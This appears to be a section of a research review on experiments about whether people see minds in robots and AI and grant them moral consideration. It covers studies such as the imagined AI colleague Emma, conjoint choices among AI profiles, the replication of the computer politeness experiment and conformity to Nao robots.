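The figures are average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, that George can feel pain or has a range of mental capacities. Harm raised the pain rating in every row, by 0.2 to 0.6 points. But the average never reached 3, so most readers still denied that the robot could feel pain. Simulated emotion raised the pain rating more than harm did, by about 0.8 points in the first replication and 1.0 in the second.

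Simulated emotion did not clearly make harm matter more. In the second replication, harm raised the rating more for the emotional George (0.59 against 0.23), but a gap of that size could plausibly be due to chance.

Harm hardly changed the ratings of overall mind, whereas Ward's team had found an increase. Wieringa's team looked for an explanation with *mediation analysis*, which splits the effect of harm into two parts. The indirect part is the effect of harm through the pain rating. In the second replication, harm raised the pain rating by about 0.4 of a point, and people who rated pain one point higher tended to rate overall mind about half a point higher. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about +0.20. The direct part is the difference between people who gave the same pain rating but read different stories. Those who had read about harm rated George's mind 0.21 of a point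 lower. The two parts nearly cancel, giving a total effect of 0.20 − 0.21 = −0.01. In the first replication, the total was 0.13 − 0.18 = −0.05.

Positive and negative effects can therefore appear in the same dataset, a pattern statisticians call suppression because each effect hides the other. Wieringa and colleagues conclude that people both humanise and dehumanise a robot when someone harms it, and they offer three possible reasons for the negative effect. Readers may deny the robot a mind to justify the harm. They may react automatically to the cruelty and then correct themselves on reflection. Or a robot that seems to have emotions may unsettle them, and they may cope by denying that it has a mind.

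A more ordinary explanation also fits these figures. Suppose the stabbing story raises people's ratings of George's pain but doesn't change their other beliefs about George. The total effect on overall mind would then be zero. People who rate George higher on pain would still tend to rate George higher on other capacities, whichever story they had read, so the indirect part would be positive. The direct part would then have to be negative for the two to add up to zero, even if nobody had dehumanised the robot. Wieringa's team suggest experiments that encourage or prevent reflection, which could help show whether the negative part reflects a real psychological process. For now, the replications support a small effect of harm on perceived pain, but not the broader claim that harm makes people see more mind in a robot.

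### Descriptions of AI and the words of AI

Journalists and researchers often write that an AI system "thinks" or "hallucinates", and critics worry that such language misleads the public. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested part of this worry on 815 people in the United States. Each person answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Some read about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and others about the systems that recommend films and products. The articles came in two versions with the same content. In one version, for example, people read that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

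Hou's team measured 13 outcomes, including opinions on who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it and whether it will replace doctors and teachers. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses and can therefore provide evidence that an effect is absent. When the data for the two technologies were combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect of wording on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. Another group read articles about the dangers of AI and became much more negative about its impact on society and less confident in safety testing, so one reading session can change at least some opinions.

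None of these questions was about whether AI has a mind. A person could come to believe that a chatbot thinks and still hold the same view on who should pay when it gives bad advice. The closest measure was a writing task in which participants described a conversation between a person and a chatbot. Among those who had read about language models, there was strong evidence that humanlike wording in what they read did not affect how often they used such wording themselves. Participants had presumably seen such phrases many times before, so a few more pages may have added little. Hou and colleagues leave open the possibility that repeated exposure has an effect.

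A chatbot's own words may matter more. Kang, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI*, asked 123 South Korean adults to rate how conscious the AI seemed in each of 99 passages written by Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic. The researchers scored the passages on eight features and tested which features predicted each person's ratings. The features predicted the ratings of 82 people better than chance. Self-reflection raised ratings for the most people, with a clear effect for 39, followed by expressions of emotion, with 35. Heavy use of factual knowledge mostly lowered ratings, also with a clear effect for 39 people. People differed in what they responded to, and fluent language made the AI seem more conscious to one group but less conscious to another.

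This was not a scenario experiment, because Kang and colleagues did not take one passage and change only one feature of it. A passage in which a chatbot reflects on its inner states is likely to be about consciousness, so its subject may have influenced people as much as its style.

### An imagined colleague called Emma

All these experiments concern machines that exist or nearly exist. In *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, Ladak and Caviola (2025) instead asked people to imagine AI systems indistinguishable from humans. Their five experiments had 3,455 participants in total. In the PRISM podcast interview *A Future with Digital Minds?*, Caviola described the main experiment, which had more than 1,000 American participants.

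Participants imagined working for a company in the year 2100 and meeting a new colleague, Emma, in a one-hour video call. She was warm and a little shy, and she talked about her life and her dreams. Participants then learned that Emma was an AI. They rated from 0 to 100 how far Emma, ChatGPT, an ant, a chimpanzee and a human have "real feelings". Caviola recalled averages of about 10 for ChatGPT, perhaps 45 for the ant, close to 100 for the human and somewhat lower than that for the chimpanzee.

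Six groups read different versions. Each of the first five versions kept everything in the one before and added something.

| Version | Average rating of Emma's feelings |
|---|---|
| Humanlike behaviour in one video call | Just above ChatGPT |
| All experts agree that she has feelings | Higher, but far below the ant |
| Daily contact for a year and a strong emotional bond | Slightly higher, still below the ant |
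| She is an exact digital copy of a human brain | Very slightly below the ant |
| She has a robot body that looks and moves like a human's | Level with the ant |
| She was a human friend, and chips gradually replaced her brain cells | Above the ant, but closer to it than to the chimpanzee |

Caviola (2025), in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*, gives more exact figures for expert agreement, but the sentence reporting them matches them to the wrong groups. The averages were apparently 8.60 points without expert agreement and 13.83 with it.

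The size of the other effects is less certain. Ladak and Caviola call the ratings of even the most advanced systems very low, which is hard to reconcile with the ant's score of 45. Caviola may have remembered that score as higher than it was. If he remembered it correctly, the four additions up to the robot body raised Emma's rating by roughly 30 points, which is a lot for a few sentences of text. Because each version kept the earlier additions, the experiment also can't show how much the copied brain would have mattered without the experts and the friendship.

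The gradual change from a human had the largest effect. In that version Emma had a human past, kept her memories and still had a biological body, any of which could explain the result. The body is a less likely explanation given an earlier version of the experiment described in Caviola's paper. In that experiment, an Emma with a biological body and a chip holding a copy of a human brain scored about the same as an ant, and no higher than an Emma with a robot body. People may find it easier to believe that a friend still has feelings after such a change than that a machine has developed them.

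The averages also don't show how strongly participants disagreed. Many rated the more advanced systems very low and many others very high. In the earlier version, 44% thought that AI could never have feelings, 31% were unsure and 25% thought it was possible.

An imagined system can show which arguments fail to persuade people today. Anyone who thinks that feelings depend only on how a brain processes information should accept that an exact copy of a human brain would have feelings. Many participants evidently do not hold this view, and many of them mentioned Emma's lack of biology. But some may have refused to accept the story. In another study by Carter Allen and Caviola, participants read that a "digital human" had exactly the same capacities for suffering and pleasure as a biological one, but still credited it with only about half as much sentience. When people reject a stated fact in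 this way, a low rating may mean that they think a machine like Emma would have no feelings, or that they don't believe such a machine could ever exist.

People's reactions to an imagined system are a poor guide to how they will react to a real one. People are bad at predicting their own emotions, and spending a few seconds reading that they have had a year of friendship with a system doesn't make them attached to it. Some participants may also have pictured something more robotic than the text described. Answers also depend on how the question is asked. When a national survey asked 750 Americans in the abstract when AI might have subjective experience, the median answer was a 50% chance by 2050, which seems much less sceptical than the ratings of Emma.

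Allen and Caviola also tested how a real conversation affects people's beliefs. They instructed GPT-4 to express suffering whenever a participant chose to "harm" it in a game for money, and it responded with vivid descriptions of pain and pleas to stop. Participants' average rating of its capacity to suffer rose from 9.5 before the game to 15.1 after it, on a scale where 100 meant a human's capacity. Most participants seem to have thought the chatbot was pretending. But they had only just met it, and someone who has confided in an AI companion for a year might be less likely to dismiss its distress as an act.

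## Scenario experiments on what makes people grant a machine moral consideration

People may refuse to harm a machine without believing that it can suffer. Caviola reports that when researchers asked participants why they were reluctant to harm an AI, many said that harming one was "just wrong", or that it would show bad character or a tendency to harm others. So a feature that makes people see a mind in a machine may not make them think the machine matters morally. In some scenario experiments, researchers therefore measure moral consideration directly by asking how wrong it would be to harm a machine, what protection it should have, or whether people would sacrifice it to save someone.

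### How a conjoint experiment works

Most scenario experiments vary only one or two features of a machine, so they can't show which of many features matters most. In a *conjoint experiment*, researchers vary many features at once. The participant sees two profiles side by side and chooses between them. Here is a small invented pair:

| Feature | AI A | AI B |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Humanlike | None |
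| Expresses emotions | Not at all | To a great extent |
| Cooperates with humans | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Purpose | Work for a business | Companionship |

Suppose a participant is asked which AI it would be more morally wrong to harm, and chooses B. We can't tell much from that choice alone, because either B's emotions or its companionship could explain it. But a computer fills in the profiles at random, so across the thousands of pairs that participants judge, AIs that express emotions have humanlike bodies, business jobs and other features about as often as AIs that don't.

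If participants choose 60% of the AIs that express emotions to a great extent and 40% of those that express none, the 20-percentage-point difference must come from the emotions or from chance. Researchers call this difference the average marginal component effect because it is averaged over all combinations of the other features.

### Eleven features compared

Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, used this method with 1,163 US residents. They took seven features from earlier research and added four that people in a preliminary study had rated as important. To keep the task manageable, they showed each participant only seven of the 11 features. Each participant made 13 choices, which gave 30,238 profiles. The profiles described what an AI does rather than what it feels, because some people think no AI could feel anything.

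| Change in the profile | Increase in the chance that people choose it (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 23.7 |
| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Has a humanlike body instead of none | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Is for companionship instead of entertainment | 11.5 |
| Uses human language | 11.3 |
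| Acts autonomously | 10.6 |
| Runs a complex program | 9.1 |
| Is intelligent "to a great extent" instead of "somewhat" | 8.4 |

Unless marked otherwise in the table, each change is from "not at all" to "to a great extent". The margin of error is about two points either way, so the top two features are practically tied, but both are clearly ahead of a complex program. Intelligence comes last partly because every AI in the study had some, so its level could vary less.

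A robot-like body added 6.6 points compared with no body, much less than a humanlike body did. For most features, the middle level had about half the effect of the highest level, so there was no sign of an uncanny valley at the humanlike end. But the words "human-like physical body" are unlikely to unsettle people the way a lifelike face can. The effects also seemed to add up, so a humanlike body, for instance, helped an AI that expressed emotions about as much as one that didn't.

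*Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities*, an earlier version of the study by Ladak, Harris and Anthis, compared two explanations for why people care about machines. One is that people think the machines can feel, in which case signs of experience should matter most and signs of agency much less. The other is that the machines resemble humans, in which case appearance and behaviour should matter too.

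The results fit the second explanation better. Acting on moral judgments had the largest effect, although the 2007 Mind Survey had grouped both morality and emotion recognition with agency. A humanlike body isn't a mental capacity. Trying to avoid damage had a fairly weak effect even though it might suggest pain. Perhaps participants saw this as ordinary engineering, since a robot vacuum cleaner that backs away from the stairs also avoids damage. Ladak and colleagues concluded that people give an AI more moral consideration the more humanlike it is in mind, body and behaviour.

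The part of this conclusion about bodies is less secure than the rest. The team argued that a humanlike body must matter in itself, because the profiles also included emotions and other signs of a mind. But each participant saw only seven features, so about 40% of the people who saw information about the AI's body weren't told whether it expressed emotions. They may have guessed from the body that it had feelings.

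In the 2024 version, Ladak and colleagues emphasised that four of the five strongest features concern how well an AI behaves towards people. They suggest that people see AI as a threat and give it full moral consideration only if it seems to mean well. This explanation is plausible, but they did not measure whether participants felt threatened.

### What a forced choice leaves out

Participants in this experiment had to choose one AI from every pair, so they chose half of all the profiles regardless of how much they cared about AI. Someone who thinks that harming an AI is trivial can still say which of two AIs it would be worse to harm.

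After participants made their choices, Ladak's team asked them whether it could ever be wrong to harm an artificial being. Those who thought it could not be wrong had chosen in nearly the same way as everyone else, with a possible difference only for intelligence. The team took this as a sign that their estimates were reliable. It also means that we can infer almost nothing from the estimates about how strong people's concern is, since two groups that disagree about whether AIs matter at all produced nearly the same figures.

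The 23.7 points for moral judgment therefore show that this feature strongly affects *which* AI people choose, but not whether they would pay, vote or take any trouble to protect it. To learn that, researchers have to ask for ratings on a scale with a meaningful zero, or make people give something up for the machine.

### Robots against human lives

Nijssen, Müller and colleagues (2019), in *Saving the robot or the human?*, used a rescue dilemma that asked people whether they would sacrifice a robot to save a group of humans. Participants were less willing to sacrifice humanlike robots than mechanical ones. According to *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), a summary from Radboud University, they were also less willing when the researchers presented the robot as a conscious being with its own thoughts, experiences, pain and emotions.

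This is stronger evidence of concern than a choice between two AIs, because the alternative was to let people come to harm. But it still compares robots with each other, and willingness to sacrifice a robot can fall even if most people would still save the humans. Some participants may also have hesitated because they dislike sacrificing anything that seems human, without thinking that a robot's life is worth as much as a person's. Nijssen questioned whether robots built as helpers should provoke such feelings.

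### Autonomy and sentience

A robot with its own thoughts and emotions differs from an ordinary machine in at least two ways. It may act independently, and it may feel. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in four experiments with 2,702 US adults.

Participants read about Corion, an imaginary AI assistant. In the autonomous version, Corion could turn itself on at any time. When a breeze cooled the room, Corion stopped its calculations and decided to read about wind and heat instead. In the sentient version, Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze. Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and told it to work overtime. Participants then answered questions about Corion's mind and about robots and AIs in general.

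The first experiment varied only autonomy and the second only sentience. Autonomy raised agreement that robots and AIs deserve good treatment by about 0.6 of a point on a seven-point scale. Sentience raised it by about 0.3, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. But neither experiment isolated one property, because participants made assumptions about what the text left out. Those who learned only that Corion was sentient rated its autonomy about 37 points higher on a 100-point scale, and those who learned only that it was autonomous rated its sentience about 30 points higher.

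The third and fourth experiments solved this problem by telling every participant about both properties, describing Corion as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Each property tended to raise moral consideration but explained only about 1% to 4% of the variation in people's answers. Lima and colleagues had found a similarly small effect in their survey on robot rights, where the words "fully autonomous" raised support by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The Corion effects may be small partly because the moral questions concerned all robots and AIs, and a page about one imaginary assistant gives people little reason to change their views of the rest.

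People who read that Corion had neither property gave clearly lower moral ratings than the other three groups. In the fourth and largest experiment, however, ratings were not clearly higher when Corion had both properties than when it had one. This differs from the conjoint results, in which each extra feature increased moral consideration.

Pauketat and colleagues conclude that sentience affects people's reactions more than autonomy does. This is clear for ratings of Corion's mind, which sentience raised by about 45 points out of 100 in the second experiment and autonomy raised by about 28 in the first. It is less clear for moral consideration, where autonomy had the larger effect across the first two experiments. In the fourth, sentience and autonomy had similar effects on one of the two moral measures. The conclusion is based on an overall comparison that pooled moral ratings with ratings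 of mind, threat and policy.

Autonomy also raised agreement that robots and AIs may harm people in all three experiments that varied it, though it explained only 0.3% of the variation in the largest one. Sentience raised perceived harm in the second experiment but not in the third or fourth. Perhaps readers in the second experiment assumed that a sentient AI would be autonomous, and feared that autonomy.

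This seems to conflict with Gray and Wegner's finding that a computer with feelings unsettled people, while one that could plan hardly did, but people can find something creepy without expecting it to hurt anyone. Autonomy raised both perceived harm and moral consideration, so seeing AI as a threat doesn't simply cancel people's concern for it.

Sentience increased support for banning advanced AI in the second experiment, reduced it in the third and had no effect in the fourth. Pauketat's team suggested that the third result might reflect news coverage after ChatGPT's release, or the explicit labels "autonomy" and "sentience" in the text. They removed the labels for the fourth experiment, but sentience still did not increase support. Autonomy had no clear effect on support for bans in any experiment.

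### Videos of robot abuse

Videos may provoke stronger reactions than written descriptions. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed each of 201 people one of three videos, about 35 seconds long, of people mistreating a robot. One robot looked like a mechanical spider, one walked on two legs, and one was a humanoid, the Unitree G1. Viewers of either two-legged robot reported about 1.1 points more anger than viewers of the spider and were more willing to accept the robot as a companion.

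Yang's team concluded that humanlike features determine whether people extend moral consideration to robots. The videos can't establish this because they showed different acts. In the spider video, a person tears off the robot's legs one by one. In the other two, people laugh at the robots while kicking and pushing them until they fall. Some viewers took the dismemberment for a technical test, whereas laughing and kicking looks like bullying. A fair comparison would show the same act done to each robot and include robots that nobody harms, since deliberate harm can itself make people see slightly more capacity for pain in a robot.

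The viewers' written comments are more useful because they reveal different reasons for concern. Many who saw the spider said a robot is just a machine and that ordinary property law protects it well enough. A few felt sorry for it but called this feeling irrational or said they could not explain it. Viewers of the two-legged robots often condemned the attackers' character. One asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" This resembles the argument Darling drew from Kant. Others thought robots should have legal protection only if they become sentient.

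Yang and colleagues also divided participants by how much weight they gave to care and fairness compared with loyalty, authority and purity. Even in the group that gave relatively more weight to the last three, about 40% of those who saw a two-legged robot supported some legal protection, while those who saw the spider generally opposed it. Anger at a video and support for a law are only reported reactions, and finding out how people treat a robot in front of them requires experiments with real machines.

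### Perceived mind and blame

Seeing a mind in a machine can also lead people to blame it. In the first study in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) gave 180 people scenarios based on real incidents, such as one in which an AI gave high-status people priority for COVID-19 vaccines. When asked to divide up the responsibility, participants assigned an average of 8% to the AI, 40% to the programmer, 35% to the company and 17% to the government.

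People who saw more mind in the AI blamed it more. Each additional point of perceived experience on a seven-point scale was associated with about 4 more percentage points of responsibility, compared with only 1 for each point of agency. This was unexpected because the Mind Survey had linked punishment mainly to agency. However, Joo measured experience with only two questions, about emotions and personality, and having a personality is not the same as being able to feel.

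Joo then ran two experiments that varied the AI's apparent mind. In one, 163 people read about an unnamed AI or about an AI named Tay, described as a tall 30-year-old man who likes hiking and coffee and has a dog. The personal details raised the AI's blame rating from 2.36 to 3.03 on a seven-point scale. In the other, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. The AI's share of the responsibility rose from 5.8% to 10.2% when it was named Tony and described as playing the guitar and being able to make intentional decisions. The company's share fell from 29.5% to 23.2%.

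These results are only weak evidence for the worry that a company could avoid blame by giving its AI a name and a personality. In the Tony experiment, the shares of blame had to add up to 100%, so any extra blame on the AI had to come from somebody else. In the Tay experiment, participants rated each party separately, and blame on the company did not fall. Joo also used one-tailed tests for the Tony experiment, which are more lenient because they look for a difference only in the predicted direction. With the usual two-tailed tests, neither of the experiment's two changes would have been statistically significant.

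In the conjoint experiment, acting on moral judgments increased moral consideration for an AI more than almost anything else. This result does not support the theory of *moral typecasting* for AI, which Gray and Wegner proposed for how people see others in 2009. According to this theory, people tend to see others either as agents who do right and wrong or as patients who suffer, but not as both, so they might be expected to sympathise less with an AI that they hold responsible.

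### Relations instead of capacities

The social-relational approach of Coeckelbergh and Gunkel is a view about what people ought to do, so psychological data can't refute it. But the approach suggests a rival explanation of what people actually do, which is that they first deal with a machine socially and grant it moral standing as a result, whatever they think of its capacities.

Lima, Zhunis and colleagues (2021), in *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI*, tested this idea with AI-generated art. In the first study, 140 people put a price on each of ten images and rated the mind of the AI that had made them. Some rated the AI before seeing the images and others afterwards. On a scale from 0 to 4, the average rating for experience was 0.25 before and 0.42 after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

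In the second study, 263 people also saw what others had supposedly thought the images were worth. Some saw typical prices, while others saw prices three times higher or lower. Participants then rated the AI's moral standing using statements such as "deserves protection". The average rating was 1.17 out of 4, and neither seeing the images nor learning their supposed value made a clear difference.

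This was a weak test because, as Lima and colleagues acknowledge, looking at pictures for a few minutes doesn't amount to a relationship. One of Coeckelbergh's conditions for giving a robot moral standing is that its user feels attachment to it and empathy for it. A high price for a picture doesn't create such a bond with the program that made it. The first study also had too few participants to detect a small effect reliably.

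One result suggests that perceived capacities and relations are hard to separate. People who rated the AI's mind first priced its images at an average of $2,149, compared with $3,244 among those who priced the images first. Thinking about what the AI lacks may have changed how people responded to its work. This effect did not appear in the second study.

The conjoint experiment offers some support for the relational explanation. People were 8 to 12 percentage points more likely to choose an AI meant for companionship than one with any other purpose, even though the profiles also described the AI's other features. But people may have chosen companions because they sound more capable of feeling. In a better test, people would live with identical machines for several weeks, some as companions and others as tools, and then rate the machines' capacities and moral standing separately.

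### Information and argument

Support for robot rights also depends on what people have just read. In their 2020 survey, Lima and colleagues asked for participants' opinions before and after showing them one of four sets of cards. Cards about companies, rivers and other non-human holders of rights raised average support the most, by 0.4 of a point. Cards explaining that scholars disagree about the requirements for legal personhood raised it by 0.14, and cards about the limited rights of slaves, women and children by 0.13. A general explanation that legal personhood is not only for humans had an effect in between.

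Every participant read one of these sets, so there was no control group. Answering the same questions twice may have caused some of the change, but it can't explain why one set of cards had three times the effect of another.

The examples of non-human rights holders raised support most, by 0.55 to 0.60 of a point, for letting machines sue and be sued, enter contracts and own assets. Companies already have these rights, so participants may have learned that legal personhood can be a practical arrangement, without caring any more about machines. Support for protection from cruelty, the right most closely connected with moral concern, did not clearly change, but it was already positive, which left less room for an increase.

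About 17% of the participants whose average answer had opposed robot rights gave an average answer in favour after reading the cards. Lima's team measured this immediately, so nobody knows how long the change lasted. All four sets of cards were somewhat favourable to robot rights, so the experiment can't show whether arguments against such rights would shift opinion just as easily.

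## Laboratory experiments on whether people treat machines as social partners

Ratings and scenario experiments record what people say about machines. In other experiments, researchers put people in front of a machine and check whether they follow the same social rules as they would with a person, such as being polite, siding with a teammate or going along with a group.

### The claim that computers are social actors

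In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and colleagues at Stanford University argued that people automatically apply social rules to computers, even though they know computers aren't people. Researchers call this claim "computers are social actors" (CASA). In *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) offered an evolutionary explanation. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so people never evolved a separate way of responding to things that only seem social. They thought people could override the response, but only with effort.

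Reeves and Nass distinguished treating a machine socially from anthropomorphism. They thought people rarely believe a machine has human qualities, but can be polite to a computer even when they are certain it has no feelings to hurt. If so, people's ratings of a machine's mind may poorly predict how they will treat it.

They would take a finding about how people treat each other, replace one of the people with a computer, and run the experiment again.

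### The politeness experiment

In the best-known experiment, Reeves and Nass tested whether people evaluate a computer more kindly when that same computer collects the evaluation. Similarly, dinner guests will probably give kinder answers about the meal to the cook than to a friend who asks later.

Researchers invited 22 experienced computer users to a laboratory, one at a time. A computer that displayed only text and buttons taught each person 20 facts about American life, such as how many teenagers kiss on a first date. It then gave a test, marked it, and praised its own performance as a teacher.

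Next, the participants rated the teaching computer on 22 adjectives, such as "competent" and "friendly". Half answered on the computer that had taught them, and half on a different computer across the room. Everyone had received the same lesson, so the groups differed only in which computer they answered on.

People who answered on the teaching computer gave it higher ratings on 20 of the 22 adjectives. Reeves and Nass interpreted this difference as politeness. The ratings in this group also varied less, which the researchers took as further evidence of politeness, because people tend to give more similar answers when they are being polite than when they are being honest.

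Afterwards, all participants denied that they would ever change an answer to be polite to a computer. Reeves and Nass concluded that the response was unconscious, but anyone who had been polite on purpose might have been embarrassed to admit it. Reeves and Nass also thought it unlikely that people were being polite to the programmer, because participants who used two computers assumed the same person had programmed both, and so had no reason to be more honest on the second.

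The result also held when the computers spoke and when the comparison group filled in a paper questionnaire. But in every version, the comparison group turned away from the teaching computer before rating it. People may simply rate a lesson more favourably while still sitting where it took place.

### The failure to reproduce the effect

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people at a Dutch university, following the original scripts. Participants rated the computer from 1 to 9 on each adjective. The average was 5.7 whether they answered on the teaching computer or on an identical one next door, and the ratings varied by about the same amount in both groups. In the original, the averages were 5.6 on the teaching computer and 4.5 on the other one.

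The new results rule out anything close to the original difference of more than 1.5 standard deviations, but a small true difference of about 0.3 standard deviations could easily have gone undetected.

Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. The original participants used computers every day, but mostly for email and word processing, so a computer that taught them and praised itself was new to them. Alternatively, the original effect may have been smaller than reported, since a study with only about ten people in each group can greatly overestimate an effect by chance.

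Participants today may also assume that all computers share data online. If they thought their answers would reach the teaching computer anyway, they may have been polite on both machines, as Heyselaar acknowledges. Both new averages are close to the "polite" average from the 1990s, which fits this idea, but students in another country three decades later may have rated the lesson differently for many other reasons.

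Other researchers have replied that the claim should still hold for chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* gives two reasons: chatbots are still new, and they give richer social cues than a desktop computer. If novelty produces the effect, people should become less polite to chatbots as they get used to them, but if humanlike cues produce it, people should become more polite as chatbots improve. Heyselaar tested one old technology at one time, so the replication can't show which explanation is right.

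The politeness experiment also had no human teacher for comparison, so it couldn't show that people treat computers as much like people as the 1990s claim suggests. Later experiments that compared responses to people and machines often found a difference. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that participants tried harder to appease or engage an interviewer they believed was human than one they believed was a computer. *One size fits all?* used a test of social mindfulness, which measures small acts of consideration such as leaving someone else a choice. Participants were less considerate towards robots than towards humans, even after the researchers adapted the test to suit robots.

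### Computers as teammates

In *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996), 56 students ranked 12 items, such as water and a mirror, by how useful they would be for surviving in a desert. They then discussed each item with a computer, whose ranking always differed from their own by the same amount, and ranked the items again.

The researchers told some students that they and the computer were both on the "blue team", and told others that they were a "blue individual" working with a "green computer". Separately, they told some students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and others that they would be evaluated on their own work alone.

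Students who shared an evaluation with the computer felt more like its teammates, rated its information as better and friendlier, and moved their final rankings closer to the computer's. The shift in rankings was large, at roughly 0.9 standard deviations. The team name had no clear effect on any measure.

Nass and colleagues concluded that people readily form teams with computers, but sharing an evaluation also gives people a practical reason to listen to the computer's advice. The team name was a purer test of a social response because it didn't change the task. In earlier research, a team name and badge had been enough to make people listen more to human teammates. With 28 students on each side of the comparison, however, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the name.

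### Conformity to robots

Psychologists distinguish two reasons for going along with a group. In *informational* conformity, people think the others are probably right. In *normative* conformity, they want to fit in, even if they can see that the others are wrong. People also follow a satnav because they expect it to be right, so only normative conformity clearly involves treating the others as social partners.

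The classic test of normative conformity is Solomon Asch's line experiment from the 1950s. A participant says which of three lines matches a fourth, after several actors have given their answers aloud. The task is easy, but on some trials the actors all give the same wrong answer. Asch's participants went along with them on about a third of those trials.

In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Vollmer, Read and colleagues repeated this test with 60 adults. Twenty worked alone, twenty sat with three human actors, and twenty sat with three Nao robots, which are humanlike and 58 centimetres tall. The robots had names and different voices, looked at the screen before answering, and sometimes glanced at the participant afterwards. On 12 of the 18 trials, the actors or robots all gave the same wrong answer.

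The human actors cut the odds of a correct answer to about a fifth of those for people working alone. The robots had no detectable effect. An earlier experiment by Brandstetter and colleagues, with four Nao robots, had found that adults followed other people but not robots, even when the right answer was unclear.

Vollmer and colleagues then tested 43 children aged seven to nine; 22 sat with the robots and 21 worked alone. The children with robots made more mistakes than those working alone when the robots were wrong, but not when the robots were right. About 74% of their mistakes matched the robots' answer, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen between the two wrong lines at random. The children may have been deferring to the adult experimenter, who had treated the robots as fellow participants. The study also had no group of children with human companions, so we don't know whether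 children conform to robots as much as to other children.

The adults' resistance is a problem for the claim that *all* people automatically respond to machines as social actors. But a small robot may not seem like an adult's peer, and a group made up only of robots is unusual. *Adults still can't resist* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) instead used a group with a single robot and found that the robot did induce normative conformity in adults. When the robot disagreed with the majority and gave the correct answer, participants conformed less and made fewer mistakes, though the effect was weaker than with a human dissenter. When it gave a different wrong answer, participants also conformed less but were no more accurate.

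Differences between tasks explain some of the other conflicting results. According to *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people conform less to robots than to humans on simple visual tasks, but robots have more informational influence when the answer is uncertain, such as when people judge someone's emotions. However, *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025) describes the findings on groups of robots as inconsistent.

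In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026) tried to measure both kinds of influence in one task. Sixty people played an assistant doctor choosing between two illnesses, one of which was appendicitis. They saw one symptom and up to three diagnoses, each from a human or an AI. Every symptom and diagnosis was right two times out of three, so each one pointing to appendicitis doubled its odds. One such clue made appendicitis 67% likely, two made it 80% and three made it 89%.

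Because the clues were equally accurate, a participant trying to be accurate should have given the same weight to a human's diagnosis as to an AI's. Zhong and colleagues treated any extra weight as normative influence. They found that humans and AIs had similar informational influence, but humans had more normative influence. In a second study, in which the advisers' accuracy varied, the difference in normative influence disappeared.

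However, the advisers were entries in a fictional medical record, so participants had nobody to please. Participants may have given the human doctors' advice more weight because they didn't fully believe the AI was equally accurate. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people take advice from machines than that they feel less social pressure from them.

People may also follow a machine because it argues well. In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026), 22 secondary school students worked on a geometry problem with a robot that defended a wrong solution. All the students had produced evidence for the right one, yet 14 ended up agreeing with the robot, 11 of them only after a debate. The study had no comparison group that read the same arguments on paper, so we can't tell how much the robot itself contributed.

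One recent result is hard to reconcile with the theory that people who lack company seek it in machines. Lee, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Conforming to AI vs. humans*, compared conformity to AI and human opinions among 354 people. Those who reported more social exclusion conformed less to the AI's opinions, but no less to human ones. The researchers measured exclusion but did not vary it, so something else about excluded people may explain the difference.

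### Judging all AIs by the misconduct of one

People often judge a whole group by what one member does, especially if they don't belong to the group. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) tested whether people do the same with AI. In their first experiment, 720 people read about an assistant, either a chatbot or a human, and then judged both that assistant and all assistants of the same kind. When the assistant had acted immorally, participants saw the whole group as less moral and less deserving of moral concern. This happened about equally for chatbots and humans.

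The second experiment, with 684 people, gave the assistant a name and described it simply as an AI or a human. One AI's bad behaviour still lowered opinions of AIs in general, but one human's no longer lowered opinions of humans. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and suggest that people see AIs as more like one another than humans are.

Participants may have had good reason to generalise more about AI than about humans. Many chatbots run on the same few underlying models, so a fault in one is some evidence about others. The human group was also unusual, because it included the participants themselves and everyone they knew. Even so, the results suggest that one company's badly behaved chatbot could reduce people's concern for other companies' systems.

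### Perceived mind and companionship

Few of the experiments on politeness, teams and conformity measured how much mind participants saw in the machine. Reeves and Nass chose experienced users because they assumed such people were unlikely to think that computers have feelings.

Banks and Li tested the connection more directly in their Replika experiment. Half of the 46 participants read beforehand that the companion, Jackie, had a "deep mind and emotion", and the other half read that it had neither. They reasoned that if people respond to social cues automatically, the description should not affect whether Jackie seems a suitable companion.

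Participants rated two aspects of companionship with Jackie from 1 to 7, and most were doubtful about both. Ratings of whether Jackie could inspire them or make them a better person averaged 3.29, and ratings of whether they could feel present and in step with Jackie averaged 2.55. Describing Jackie as having a mind raised the second rating but had no clear effect on the first.

This is only tentative evidence that seeing a mind in a machine makes it seem more companionable, because the descriptions had no statistically clear effect on how much mind participants saw in Jackie. The warmer description also mentioned a "warm personality" and "meaningful social connections", which could have raised the rating without changing participants' beliefs about Jackie's mind.

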